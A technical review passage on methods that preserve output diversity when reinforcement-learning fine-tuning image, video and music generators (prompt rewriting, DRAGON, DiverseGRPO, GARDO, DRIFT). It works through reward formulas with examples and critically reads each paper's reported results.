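The reward compares each rewrite with R, not with the other rewrites in its GRPO group, so identical rewrites in a group would all earn the same reward. The language model learns to extend a list of prompts. In use, it writes one prompt, receives that prompt back as part of its instructions, writes a second that should differ from the first, and continues until there are enough. The variety of the final set comes from showing the model its earlier prompts, whereas a diversity bonus aims to make independent runs differ.

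### Results on Wan2.1 and CogVideoX

For the main test, Kazimi and colleagues generated 20 videos from each of 200 prompts. Besides the Vendi score, they report truncated CLIP entropy (TCE) and truncated Inception entropy (TIE), which estimate the spread of the frames' embeddings in two different networks. Promptist and Prompt-A-Video are earlier prompt rewriters. The table gives the results with Wan2.1, an openly available video generator. Its last four rows show Kazimi and colleagues' own model at different stages or with parts of the reward removed.

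| Source of the prompts | TCE | TIE | Vendi score | CLIP match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 19.76 | 39.70 | 9.20 | 0.280 |
| Promptist | 19.79 | 37.58 | 8.26 | 0.290 |
| Prompt-A-Video | 15.72 | 24.10 | 8.45 | 0.304 |
| GPT-5 | 16.71 | 29.27 | 8.15 | 0.305 |
| Supervised training only | 14.05 | 17.13 | 11.05 | 0.251 |
| Relevance reward only | 20.06 | 35.66 | 8.87 | 0.283 |
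| Determinant reward only | 27.05 | 45.21 | 11.72 | 0.255 |
| Full method | 31.95 | 49.09 | 11.29 | 0.311 |

With CogVideoX, a second open generator, the full method raised the Vendi score from 8.10 to 10.30 and TCE from 22.21 to 27.59. On a five-point scale, viewers rated the diversity of four-clip sets at 4.07 for the full method and 3.10 for plain Wan2.1. The rewriting adds 0.58 seconds to the 85 seconds Wan2.1 needs per video.

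The comparison with other rewriters is a weak test, because Promptist was built to produce better images and Prompt-A-Video better videos, and neither was built to increase variety. The same language model before reinforcement learning is a better baseline. Trained only to imitate the curated rewrites, it already reached a Vendi score of 11.05, and the reward stage added 0.24. By contrast, the reward stage more than doubled TCE and TIE, but the supervised model's values were the lowest in the table, below even those of the original prompts. The agent that selected the training rewrites also used TCE and TIE as criteria, so the Vendi score is the closest to a held-out measure here. The reward stage more clearly improved the match with the prompt, which rose from 0.251 to 0.311.

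Other evidence also leaves the determinant's contribution uncertain. The full method has a better CLIP match than either reward alone, although we would expect the relevance reward to do best on that measure, and Kazimi and colleagues don't explain this. In a separate test of the weights, where all scores are lower, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.9 while lowering the relevance weight from 0.9 to 0.1 increased TCE only from 16.0 to 16.9 and reduced the CLIP match from 0.305 to 0.285. If the determinant were the main source of variety, this change should have increased TCE more.

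The paper's four printed rewrites of a prompt for a water lily on a calm pond specify a minimalist drawing, a watercolor, a photorealistic view from above and a vector graphic. One rewrite of a prompt for a cat eating from a bowl on a sidewalk moves the cat to a courtyard. These are real differences, but many are changes of medium that the user didn't ask for.

### DRAGON: choosing between two versions of a batch

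In *DRAGON*, Bai, Casebeer and colleagues (2025) fine-tune the generator itself, a diffusion model that turns text into 32-second pieces of instrumental music. DRAGON is a general procedure for rewards that score a whole set, and the Vendi score is one of 20 rewards they tried.

At each training step, the model generates two clips for each of 40 prompts, from different starting noise. This gives two batches with one clip per prompt. The trainer computes each batch's reward and labels the batch with the higher reward positive and the other negative. Then, for each prompt in turn, it swaps the two clips between the batches, recomputes the positive batch's reward, and keeps the swap if the reward rises. After one pass, the positive batch's reward is at least as high as that of either original batch.

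DRAGON then adds noise to the positive and negative clips and has both the model in training and the base model remove it. The update makes the model in training better than the base model at restoring the positive clips and worse at the negative ones. Because DRAGON trains on finished clips, it needs no step-by-step probabilities, and the generator can use an ordinary deterministic sampler. That would be an advantage for flow-based image generators, which otherwise need the noisy sampling path described earlier.

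For the Vendi reward, Bai and colleagues compute K from the embeddings of CLAP, a counterpart of CLIP for sound and text. Their formula uses the eigenvalues of K without dividing by n. As printed, it could never exceed 1, but the scores they report are all well above 1, so they must have divided by n when computing them.

Training on the Vendi score alone raised it by 40.84% across the 2,185 test clips, from 12.2 to about 17.2. The table shows the loss in quality that came with this gain. Its Vendi scores are computed on random subsets of 40 clips, where the gain is smaller, at 26%. The aesthetics score is a network's prediction of human ratings, in units of the ratings' standard deviation. The CLAP score measures the match with the prompt, and the Fréchet audio distance (FAD) is the equivalent of FID for music, so lower is better.

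| Model | Vendi score | Predicted aesthetics | CLAP score | FAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.71 | 0.19 | 0.300 | 0.214 |
| Base model with 10 denoising steps instead of 40 | 10.40 | −0.48 | 0.239 | 0.344 |
| Trained on aesthetics | 10.97 | 0.62 | 0.304 | 0.243 |
| Trained on the Vendi score | 16.07 | −0.33 | 0.142 | 0.668 |
| Trained on both in random alternation | 13.29 | 0.22 | 0.285 | 0.340 |
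| Trained on FAD to users' written prompts | 13.44 | 0.26 | 0.307 | 0.223 |

The Vendi-only model's predicted aesthetics score fell by half a standard deviation, and its match with the prompts fell by more than half. All the measures in the table use CLAP embeddings, but the damage also appears in the embedding space of the generator's own audio compressor, where the distance from real music rose from 8.3 to 41.1.

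Bai and colleagues then picked one of the two rewards at random at each step, and they describe the resulting music as diverse and high in quality. The table only partly supports this. The aesthetics score rose slightly and the Vendi score rose by about 5%, but the prompt match fell a little and FAD rose to the level the base model reaches with a quarter of its usual denoising steps. FAD also increases when clips spread more widely than the real music does, so part of that rise may be harmless. Human listeners could test the claim, but the listening test covered two other models and did not include either model trained on the Vendi score.

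The last row of the table is a reference-based reward of the kind described in the previous section. It trains the model to match the distribution of its clips' embeddings to that of 800 user-written prompts, without using any recorded music. This model never trained on the Vendi score, but its Vendi score was slightly higher than that of the model that alternated between two rewards, and it did better on the other three measures. However, it had the most variety of eight runs with different references or encoders, and those eight lost 3.2% of their Vendi score on average.

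### What carries over to images

DRAGON's gain is in variety across prompts. The positive batch and the test set both hold one clip per prompt, so the Vendi score never compares two clips made from the same prompt. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about diversity collapse. The swapping procedure would also work within a prompt if the trainer filled both batches with images of that prompt.

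The prompt rewriter carries over more directly to image generators, since they accept rewritten prompts too. But it works around diversity collapse rather than fixing it. If a fine-tuned generator always returns the same face for "a portrait", a more specific prompt may produce a different one, but rewriting probably wouldn't remove a style that the model now applies to every prompt.

Images generated from a single prompt show the same subject and have similar embeddings, so their Vendi scores cover a narrower range than the maximum suggests. Eight images score 2.2 out of a possible 8 if every pair has a similarity of 0.8, and 3.0 if every pair has a similarity of 0.7. A weight λ that suits one embedding network may therefore be far too small or too large for another.

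Askari Hemmat and colleagues tested the Vendi score on images without fine-tuning. They generate images one at a time and keep the finished ones in a memory bank. At every fifth denoising step, they nudge the new image to raise the Vendi score of the bank and that image together. On prompts for everyday objects in different world regions, this raised average recall from 0.337 to 0.470. Precision fell from 0.413 to 0.349, and CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, fell from 0.242 to 0.180. Some objects came out in unrealistic shapes and colors. The music experiment showed the same trade-off, so the loss of quality doesn't seem to be specific to sound or to fine-tuning.

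To address this, they added two real photographs per object and penalized the Vendi score of the new image together with those photographs, which keeps the image close to them. Recall then rose to 0.493, with precision at 0.424 and CLIPScore at 0.254, all better than without any guidance. Using the photographs without the memory bank gave a recall of 0.464 and a precision of 0.431, so most of the benefit came from the photographs. The test favors them somewhat, though, because they come from the same dataset as the images that define recall.

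Damaged images raise the Vendi score only when they are damaged in different ways. Li, Aksan and colleagues (2026), in *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting*, measured the score for CADS, a technique that weakens the influence of the prompt early in sampling. With one ImageNet model, CADS raised the Vendi score from 13.5 to 15.0, while the share of images that a classifier assigned to the requested class fell from 88% to 75%. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, CADS ruined the images, and both the prompt-matching score and the Vendi score fell, from 0.92 to 0.40 and from 12.2 to 8.3 respectively.

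## Paying more for rare kinds of image: DiverseGRPO

The Vendi score estimates how many kinds of image a group contains, but it gives a single number for the whole group. In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu and colleagues sort the images for a prompt into kinds and give each image a bonus that is larger when the group has fewer images of that kind.

Counting is easy when the kinds of image are listed in advance. For example, the "GRPO (count)" baseline in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* counts category labels. Open-ended prompts have no such list, so DiverseGRPO uses clustering to find the kinds.

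### Sorting a group into clusters

The method, spectral clustering, takes five steps:

1. DreamSim, a network whose developers trained it to match human judgments of visual similarity, gives a distance d_ij for every pair of images in the group.
2. The trainer converts each distance into an affinity, A_ij = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ²). The affinity is 1 for identical images, 0.61 at a distance of σ and 0.01 at a distance of 3σ, so images that are far apart have almost no link.
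3. It adds up each image's affinities, then divides every A_ij by the square root of the product of the totals for i and j. This keeps images with many close neighbours from dominating.
4. It computes the eigenvectors of the resulting table and describes each image by its entries in a few of them. Images with strong links to each other get similar descriptions.
5. An algorithm called k-means sorts these descriptions into k clusters. It places k centres, assigns each image to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its images, and repeats.

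DiverseGRPO specifies the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. That is right for the standard Laplacian, which is the identity matrix minus this table, but for the table as printed, the useful eigenvectors are those with the largest eigenvalues. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, since the method would hardly work as written.

If an image's cluster holds n of the group's N images, its total reward is

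r_i + λ · √(N/n)

with λ = 0.7 in the main experiments. The trainer then computes advantages from these totals in the usual way.

### A lone front view among fifteen side views

Suppose a group of 16 images contains 15 side views and one front view, and the clustering separates them correctly. Each side view gets a bonus of √(16/15), or about 1.03, and the front view gets √16, or 4. After both are multiplied by 0.7, the front view's bonus is 2.08 larger.

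If each side view has a quality reward of 1.0 and the front view has 0.9, GRPO without the bonus gives the front view an advantage of −3.87 and each side view +0.26. With the bonus, the total rewards are 3.70 for the front view and 1.72 for each side view. The advantages become +3.87 and −0.26, so training now encourages the front view as strongly as it discouraged it before.

The bonus has no effect when all clusters are the same size. With eight images of each view, every image gets a bonus of √2, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average, so only differences in quality matter. DiverseGRPO therefore doesn't discourage repetition as such, unlike a bonus for nearest-neighbour distance. It also doesn't reward differences within a cluster or greater distance between clusters.

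The scale of the quality reward determines how much quality still counts. Liu and colleagues report average PickScores between 0.84 and 0.89. If training used the same scale, a lead of 2.08 would outweigh almost any difference in quality, and quality would mainly rank images within a cluster. Raising λ further would then change little, because GRPO divides by the spread of the totals. But Liu and colleagues found that raising λ did increase diversity, though the gain from raising it from 3 to 5 levelled off late in training, so they may have rescaled the quality reward first.

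### Where the shares settle

In a large group, n/N is close to the share w_k of the mode that the cluster represents. The bonus then adds a term to the equation for mode shares:

dw_k/dt = w_k · (r̄_k + λ/√w_k − average total reward over all modes)

As a mode becomes rare, λ/√w_k grows without limit and eventually outweighs any fixed gap in quality. The shares stop changing when every surviving mode has the same total reward. For side views with reward 1.0, front views with reward 0.9 and λ = 0.7, this means

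1.0 + 0.7/√w = 0.9 + 0.7/√(1 − w)

which gives w = 0.55. By this calculation, training settles at 55% side views and 45% front views, whereas without the bonus side views would take over completely. At λ = 0.1, the split would be 78% to 22%.

These figures assume that the clusters match the modes perfectly and that the group is large. In a group of 16, the bonus can't exceed 4, so a lone image can gain at most 2.97λ over the other 15. If λ were below about 0.034, this gain would not make up for a quality gap of 0.1, and the front views would disappear.

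### Results on SD3.5-M and FLUX.1-dev

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two openly available flow models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M) and FLUX.1-dev. The quality reward was PickScore or HPSv3, another network that predicts human preferences. Besides adding the bonus, their method constrains the early denoising steps to stay close to the base model. Their baseline was Flow-GRPO without the KL penalty, which they left out because it slows the improvement in quality.

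Each table cell lists the baseline's result, then DiverseGRPO's. FID measures the distance from the base model's images, so a lower value means fine-tuning changed the overall range of pictures less.

| Model and quality reward | DreamSim diversity | FID from base model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M, PickScore | 0.1278 → 0.1517 | 56.2 → 43.1 | 0.8809 → 0.8837 |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 0.1382 → 0.1575 | 68.7 → 62.5 | 0.8750 → 0.8779 |
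| SD3.5-M, HPSv3 | 0.1625 → 0.1851 | 34.0 → 29.8 | 0.8445 → 0.8462 |

Diversity rose by 19% in the first setting and by 14% in the other two, and PickScores were slightly higher. Two quality measures that neither reward used, ImageReward and the CLIP match with the prompt, also rose in all three settings. Liu and colleagues report on their project page that human evaluators preferred DiverseGRPO for both quality and diversity. For the prompt "A photo of a beautiful young woman, cute", the baseline gave nearly the same expression and viewpoint every time, while DiverseGRPO varied the style.

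It is harder to say how much of this comes from the bonus. The bonus uses DreamSim distances, so DreamSim diversity is not a held-out measure. FID is held out, but it favors models that stay close to the base model, which the early-step constraint enforces. The other two measures in the paper's diversity results also compare the images with the base model's, so the constraint alone could improve a fine-tuned model's results on all three.

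The ablation, in which Liu and colleagues remove parts of the method, partly separates the effects of the constraint and the bonus. They report that the constraint alone increased diversity, that adding the bonus increased it considerably more, and that the trade-off between quality and diversity was best with both. They don't discuss the bonus without the constraint. The 14% to 19% gains therefore come from the combination, and the bonus's share of them is unknown.

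### The elephant at step 720

Liu and colleagues also follow a single prompt through training. At step 720, most of the generated elephants face the same way, but one appears in side view. Its DreamSim distances from the others are clearly larger, so it gets a large bonus, and the model continues to produce side views later in training. The baseline has trouble keeping such rare images.

This is how the bonus should work, but it also shows that the method depends on luck, since the side view had to appear before the trainer could reward it. The example also covers only one prompt. A stronger test would restart training from step 720 several times, with and without the bonus, and count the side views.

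DiverseGRPO's diversity drops at first, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the model discarding low-quality images. After about 700 steps it levels off at about 0.15, while the baseline's diversity keeps falling, from 0.13 to 0.10. The mode-share equation predicts this levelling off, although the early-step constraint would also help keep diversity steady.

### How much of the lost variety comes back

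The DiverseGRPO results don't include the base model's diversity, so they don't show how much of the original variety survived. A different team, Liu and colleagues, made the comparison with the base model in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*. They tested DiverseGRPO against their own method on SD3.5-M and the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5), with PickScore or HPSv2, the predecessor of HPSv3, as the reward. The table gives the DreamSim diversity they measured, which is on a different scale from the figures above. The last column gives the share of the diversity lost under plain GRPO that DiverseGRPO kept.

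| Model and quality reward | Base model | GRPO | DiverseGRPO | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, PickScore | 0.748 | 0.380 | 0.450 | 19% |
| SD1.5, HPSv2 | 0.748 | 0.425 | 0.489 | 20% |
| SD3.5-M, PickScore | 0.647 | 0.376 | 0.440 | 23% |
| SD3.5-M, HPSv2 | 0.647 | 0.387 | 0.407 | 8% |

DiverseGRPO preserved more diversity than plain GRPO in all four settings, but it avoided less than a quarter of the diversity loss. It also reached a higher quality reward in each setting. Since diversity usually falls as the reward rises, a comparison at equal reward might show a larger benefit. The results may also understate the benefit because researchers have less reason to tune a rival method than its inventors do.

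The Vendi score rose in three settings and fell in the fourth, from 33.8 to 31.5 on SD3.5-M with HPSv2. The test used 40 images for each of 40 prompts. The base model scored 72.7, and a set of 40 images can't score above 40, so the calculation must have pooled images from different prompts. The lower score could mean that images for different prompts became more alike, which a bonus computed within one prompt's group can't prevent.

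### When there is nothing to sort

Liu and colleagues divide the images into k clusters using k-means, which requires k to be set in advance. Neither the paper's main text nor the project page gives a value for k or a rule for choosing it. If k is a fixed number greater than one, the method divides every group, even one whose images are practically identical.

Suppose 15 images are identical, one is different, and k = 2. If the odd image has an affinity of 0.1 with the others, it is clearly a different kind of picture, and the second-largest eigenvalue of the normalised table is 0.39. If the affinity is 0.99, a person might not notice the difference, and the eigenvalue is only 0.001. The second eigenvector separates the odd image from the other 15 in both cases, and k-means uses only the eigenvectors, so a barely visible change in the background gets the same bonus of 4 as a new camera angle.

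In a group of near-duplicates, the split could also be 10 to 6. Images in the smaller cluster would then receive an extra 0.26 after multiplication by λ. If k-means divides the groups differently each time, this extra reward is mostly noise, which slows training without moving the model in a consistent direction. A trivial difference that recurs is more harmful. If some portraits regularly have a slightly darker background, k-means may keep splitting the groups by background, and the bonus will make the two backgrounds equally common while every portrait shows the same face.

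Because k is fixed, the bonus also does not fall as diversity collapses. Eight side views and eight front views get the same bonuses as 16 near-copies that k-means splits into two groups of eight. By contrast, the Vendi score of the near-copies would be close to 1.

The reported results don't show whether this happened in practice. DreamSim diversity rose, which suggests that the bonus didn't reward only tiny differences, since these add little to an average distance. Some of the bonus could still have gone to them, though. The eigenvalues that the method ignores show how well separated the clusters are, so the trainer could fix the problem by setting k to the number of eigenvalues close to 1. A nearly uniform group would then form a single cluster, every image would get a bonus of 1, and the bonus would cancel out.

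Choosing k well would not help with distorted images, because they can form a cluster that really is different from the rest. Suppose a third kind of image, with badly drawn faces, has a quality reward of 0.5. With λ = 0.7, the mode-share equation settles at 44% side views, 36% front views and 20% distorted images. The total reward still includes quality, but the bonus goes to any rare image, good or bad.

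## Rewarding distinctness only in good images: GARDO

A badly drawn face can earn DiverseGRPO's bonus just by being rare. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, prevent this by restricting their diversity term to images that already score above their group's average. GARDO also includes a KL penalty that applies only to images whose rewards look untrustworthy. The diversity term acts on the advantage, after GRPO has compared the images' quality rewards:

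1. DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network, converts each image in the group into an embedding.
2. The trainer finds the sibling with the most similar embedding and records the cosine distance to it, d_i.
3. If the image's advantage A_i is positive, the trainer replaces it with A_i · d_i. Otherwise the advantage stays as it was.

He and colleagues give two reasons for this design. First, multiplication doesn't need the weight λ that an added bonus does, which must be tuned carefully so that neither the bonus nor the quality reward dominates. Second, the rule ignores below-average images, so the model can't earn reward by making a bad image that looks unusual.

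### A group with two near-duplicates

Suppose a group contains two nearly identical side views, a front view and a distorted face, with the same quality rewards as in the earlier examples. The distances are invented.

| Image | Quality reward | Advantage | Distance to nearest sibling | Advantage under GARDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side view | 1.0 | +0.73 | 0.02 | +0.015 |
| Side view | 1.0 | +0.73 | 0.02 | +0.015 |
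| Front view | 0.9 | +0.24 | 0.20 | +0.049 |
| Distorted face | 0.5 | −1.70 | 0.30 | −1.70 |

Plain GRPO encourages each side view three times as strongly as the front view. GARDO encourages the front view more than the two side views combined. The distorted face gets no benefit from being the most unusual image in the group.

However, the three positive advantages now total 0.08, down from 1.70, while the negative one is unchanged. He and colleagues describe their rule as amplifying the advantages of good, distinct images, but a multiplier below 1 can only reduce them, though by less than it reduces those of other good images.

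### How far the positive advantages shrink

Real distances are probably of a similar size. He and colleagues report an average DINOv3 distance of 21.84 between images of the same prompt for the base model, SD3.5-M. Cosine distance can't exceed 2, so this must be a percentage, or about 0.22. An image's nearest sibling is never farther away than its average sibling, so the typical multiplier should be lower still. Training should lower it further, because each group holds 24 images, compared with four per prompt in the test, and all 24 start from the same noise and differ only through the noise added along the way. In *RefMix*, Kim, Simon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned SD3.5-M with three other algorithms and measured average DINOv3 distances between 0.05 and 0.16. GARDO's rule therefore probably cuts positive advantages to a fifth of their size or less.

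The pseudocode in the GARDO appendix computes ordinary GRPO advantages and then applies the rule, without rescaling the distances or re-centring the advantages afterwards. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) calls such advantages sign-biased, because the positive and negative totals no longer match.

Experiments with language models suggest that this imbalance can preserve variety by itself. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), a model that learned only from its wrong answers kept its entropy close to the base model's, while one that learned only from its right answers lost entropy quickly. *EAPO* (2026) also links heavier positive weights to mode collapse. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) controls entropy by changing only the weight of positive advantages, without measuring how distinct an answer is.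 Image generators may respond differently because fine-tuning can't change the entropy of their denoising steps.

Even so, the group of four shows how the same thing could happen with images. The expected update depends only on the gaps between the images' advantages, because subtracting the same amount from every advantage doesn't change it. Plain GRPO puts each side view 0.49 ahead of the front view. If the trainer multiplied all three positive advantages by their average distance of 0.08, this lead would fall to 0.04. GARDO multiplies each one by its own distance instead, which puts the front view 0.03 ahead. Most of the change comes from shrinking the positive advantages, and only the front view's move from 0.04 behind to 0.03 ahead depends on which image is distinct. Training with a constant multiplier would separate the two effects, but He and colleagues don't report such a run.

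The rule removes λ but still depends on the scale of the distances. If a different vision network gave distances ten times as large, the positive advantages would be ten times stronger relative to the negative ones. The balance also shifts during training, because the distances shrink as the images become more alike. Dividing each distance by the average for the group's above-average images would fix both problems while still favoring the more distinct images.

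### What counts as a good image

The rule gives below-average images no bonus for being unusual, but "above average" only means that an image's quality reward is higher than its group's average. If all 24 faces in a group are distorted, the least distorted ones still have positive advantages, and the rule favors the most unusual of them.

An image can also earn a high reward despite a defect. In one training task, He and colleagues rewarded the model for rendering requested words correctly, and a model trained with plain GRPO learned to produce noisy images with blurry backgrounds and legible text. Such an image can have a positive advantage, and if its noise pattern is unusual, its multiplier may be higher too. GARDO relies on its selective KL penalty to deal with these images.

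The protection also depends on multiplying after the group comparison. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) multiplies the quality reward itself by a diversity score. With the distances in the table, this would give the side views 0.02, the front view 0.18 and the distorted face 0.15, so the distorted face would score higher than both side views. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises multiplied rewards because they can rank a model with worse outputs well above a nearly optimal one that lacks variety. GARDO avoids this particular error because it never moves a below-average image above an above-average one.

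### Recovering a rare cluster in a toy problem

He and colleagues first tested the rule on a small diffusion model that generates points from a mixture of Gaussian clusters. Several clusters had high rewards, and the base model gave the central one only a tenth of the probability density of the others. They compared the rule with DDPO, the policy-gradient method of Black and colleagues. DDPO hardly increased the reward with a strong KL penalty and collapsed with a weak one. With the diversity rule alone, the model covered the high-reward clusters, including the central one. The complete GARDO method also reached the maximum reward.

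The experiment shows that the rule can bring back a rare mode with a high reward, but it doesn't test whether the rule can do the same for a rare mode with a somewhat lower reward. As with DiverseGRPO, a mode has to appear in training before the rule can reward it, and the central cluster still appeared often enough for that.

The multiplier may also have behaved differently in the toy problem. DINOv3 embeds images, so He and colleagues must have measured the distance between points in some other way, which they don't specify. If they used ordinary distance, the multiplier could have exceeded 1 and actually amplified the advantages of isolated points.

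### Results with and without the diversity term

For the main ablation, He and colleagues fine-tuned SD3.5-M on two tasks. GenEval checks whether an image shows the requested objects in the right number, color and position. The text-rendering task compares the letters in the image with the requested text. The researchers measured diversity on 200 other prompts using DINOv3, as they had in training. They did not use the preference score HPSv3 in this training.

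| Model | Task score | Diversity | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 on GenEval, 0.58 on text | 21.84 | 9.70 |
| GenEval: plain GRPO | 0.95 | 15.60 | 6.73 |
| GenEval: GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 19.98 | 8.61 |
| GenEval: full GARDO | 0.95 | 24.95 | 9.27 |
| Text: plain GRPO | 0.93 | 18.15 | 8.11 |
| Text: GARDO without the diversity term | 0.91 | 19.89 | 9.22 |
| Text: full GARDO | 0.92 | 21.60 | 9.75 |

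The diversity term raised diversity by 25% on GenEval and by 9% on text rendering without lowering the task score. The HPSv3 score also rose on both tasks, so the extra variety probably doesn't come from damaged images. When He and colleagues continued the text-rendering run from 600 to 1,400 steps, the task score rose to 0.96 and diversity fell only slightly, to 21.03.

On GenEval, diversity ended above the base model's. Shrinking the positive advantages should slow the loss of variety, but it seems less likely to raise variety above the base model's level. This result is the best evidence that the distances themselves matter. It isn't conclusive, because training strongly away from failed images might also make the output more varied, and He and colleagues report one value per version without showing how much repeated runs vary.

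The gain was smaller with DiffusionNFT, an algorithm that trains on finished images without computing step probabilities. After training on GenEval, GARDO's diversity was 14.57, compared with 11.78 for DiffusionNFT without a KL penalty and 21.84 for the base model. This experiment did not include a version of GARDO without the diversity term, so that term's contribution is unknown.

In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu and colleagues tested the full GARDO method with preference scores as the quality reward. With PickScore, GARDO avoided 21% of plain GRPO's loss in DreamSim diversity on SD1.5 and 25% on SD3.5-M. With HPSv2, the figures were 21% and 9%. Liu and colleagues found similar results for DiverseGRPO. GARDO also reached a higher quality reward than plain GRPO in every case. But on SD3.5-M with HPSv2, the Vendi score fell from 33.8 to 31.7.

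That is much less protection than in He and colleagues' own GRPO experiments. The methods and measures differ in several ways, but the quality reward may explain part of the gap. Any picture with the right contents gets full marks on GenEval, so very different pictures can all be above average. A preference score also depends on style and composition, so whole kinds of image can fall below the average, and the rule doesn't help those.

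### Multiplied and added bonuses

If a third side view replaces the distorted face in the group of four, the average reward rises to 0.975 and the front view's advantage falls from +0.24 to −1.73. GARDO does not reduce this penalty, however distinct the front view is. It encouraged the front view in the original group only because the distorted face lowered the average. As training removes bad images, the average rises, and second-best modes like the front view fall below it and are penalized.

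GARDO still slows the decline of the other view, because it shrinks the advantage of the side views. If side views have share w and a typical distance d, the gap between the two views' advantages falls to w + d(1 − w) times its original size. With d = 0.02, the gap is 76% of its original size when side views make up 75% of the output, and 95% when they make up 95%, so GARDO slows the decline less as collapse proceeds.

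Rewards also vary within each view, which helps the front views a little. If the standard deviation is 0.1, about one front view in six still scores above the average when side views make up 95% of the output. But even if each of those front views gets a multiplier of 0.2, the average gap shrinks by only about a third, so the front views continue to disappear.

Adding a bonus to the reward can reverse the decline. With a total reward of r + λd and the distances in the table, the front view scores higher than a side view once λ exceeds 0.56, whatever else is in the group. But once λ exceeds 1.79, the distorted face also scores higher than the side views. The useful range of λ is between these two values, and it shifts whenever the scale of the rewards or distances changes.

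Other studies confirm that this choice is delicate. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trained language models with an added diversity term, weighted at 1, 10 or 100, and found the results highly sensitive to the weight. Kim and colleagues tested an additive version of GARDO's idea on GenEval. They standardised the quality and diversity advantages separately and used weights between 0.1 and 0.2. This increased variety but lowered the task score. They didn't test GARDO's multiplicative version, so the result doesn't show which is better for images. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* compares adding and multiplying, though it multiplies rewards rather than advantages. Multiplying did better on one of three benchmarks and about equally well on the other two.

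Multiplication also has no effect when all the images in a group score the same, because every advantage is then zero. This happens, for example, when all 24 images get full marks. An added bonus would still favor the distinct images.

A trainer can also restrict an added bonus to samples that meet a minimum quality. *Many Ways to Succeed* (2026) does this for robot-control models, adding a diversity reward only when the robot completes its task. For the portraits, a minimum quality reward of 0.8 would let front views receive the bonus and exclude the distorted faces, even in a group where front views score below average. The trainer would then have to choose both the minimum and λ, and preference scores have no natural threshold for an acceptable image.

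## Adding distance from siblings to the reward: DRIFT

An added bonus can reverse the decline of a slightly lower-scoring view, but the right weight λ depends on the scales of the rewards and the distances. DRIFT, which Liu and colleagues propose in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, puts quality and distance on a common scale before adding them. In their tests, the bonus preserves some variety. They also present a theorem that the bonus leaves the optimal model unchanged, but the theorem doesn't apply to this bonus.

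### From distances to a total advantage

For each group of G images, the trainer takes five steps:

1. DreamSim converts every image into an embedding E(x_i).
2. For each image, the trainer averages the squared distances to its siblings: d_i = average over j ≠ i of ‖E(x_i) − E(x_j)‖².
3. It lowers any d_i above an upper bound σ to σ.
4. It computes two advantages per image, one from the quality rewards and one from the clipped distances. For each, it subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation.
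5. It adds them: total advantage = quality advantage + λ · diversity advantage.

Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for SD1.5 and 0.6 for SD3.5-M, with σ = 1 for both. The table shows the method applied to the group from the GARDO example, without an upper bound. The distances are again invented.

| Image | Quality reward | Average distance | Quality advantage | Diversity advantage | Total at λ = 0.5 |
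|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side view | 1.0 | 0.17 | +0.73 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| Side view | 1.0 | 0.17 | +0.73 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| Front view | 0.9 | 0.23 | +0.24 | +0.26 | +0.37 |
| Distorted face | 0.5 | 0.30 | −1.70 | +1.53 | −0.93 |

The front view now gets slightly more encouragement than either side view. The distorted face also benefits, because DRIFT rewards distance regardless of image quality. Training still discourages the distorted face, but only a little over half as strongly as plain GRPO would.

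The upper bound, σ, limits this effect. Liu and colleagues added it because noisy or badly formed images can lie unusually far from their siblings. With σ = 0.25 in the example, the distorted face's total would fall to −1.08 and the front view's would rise to +0.62. Liu and colleagues set σ to 1, which is above the base models' average distances of 0.75 and 0.65, so it probably affects only the most unusual images.

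When the bound was too low, many images reached it early in training and counted as equally distinct. This weakened the bonus, and diversity then fell quickly. Training was less stable with σ = 2 than with σ = 1. The bound affected stability more than the final result.

### What separate normalisation changes

Multiplying all the distances or all the quality rewards by ten doesn't change the corresponding advantages. This makes it easier to reuse λ with a different reward model. It also keeps λ meaningful during training, when the spread of the quality rewards can change a lot.

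However, the bonus no longer shrinks when the images in a group become nearly identical. If 15 images are the same and one differs even slightly, the different one gets a diversity advantage of +3.87. DiverseGRPO has a similar problem with near-duplicates.

Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*. Their version of the bonus subtracts the group's average from the distances but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so tiny differences produce a tiny bonus. The trainer then again has to choose λ to suit the scale of the distances.

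Separate normalisation also affects where training settles. Suppose side views score 1.0 on average and front views 0.9, the images within each view have the same embedding, and the groups are large. Adding λ · d directly to the reward with λ = 0.5 would lead to 60% side views, by the same calculation as for the simple bonus at the start. With two separate advantages, the result depends on how much the quality scores vary within each view:

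| Standard deviation of quality within a view | Share of side views where training settles |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 91% |
| 0 | 100% |

In the top row, the gap of 0.1 between the views is small compared with the spread of scores, so the bonus outweighs it whenever side views are in the majority. In the bottom row, only the view affects quality, so the quality and diversity advantages are equal and opposite whenever side views are in the majority. The quality advantage then outweighs the diversity advantage because it has the larger weight. The same λ can therefore preserve a mode for one prompt and lose it for another.

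### A disadvantage for views in between

Because DRIFT averages squared distances, it favors images at the edges of the group. Suppose a three-quarter view lies halfway between the side and front views in DreamSim's embedding space. If the squared distance from side to front is 1, the squared distance from the three-quarter view to either is 0.25. When side and front views are equally common, a three-quarter view's average squared distance is always 0.25 lower than theirs, even if it is the only three-quarter view in a large group.

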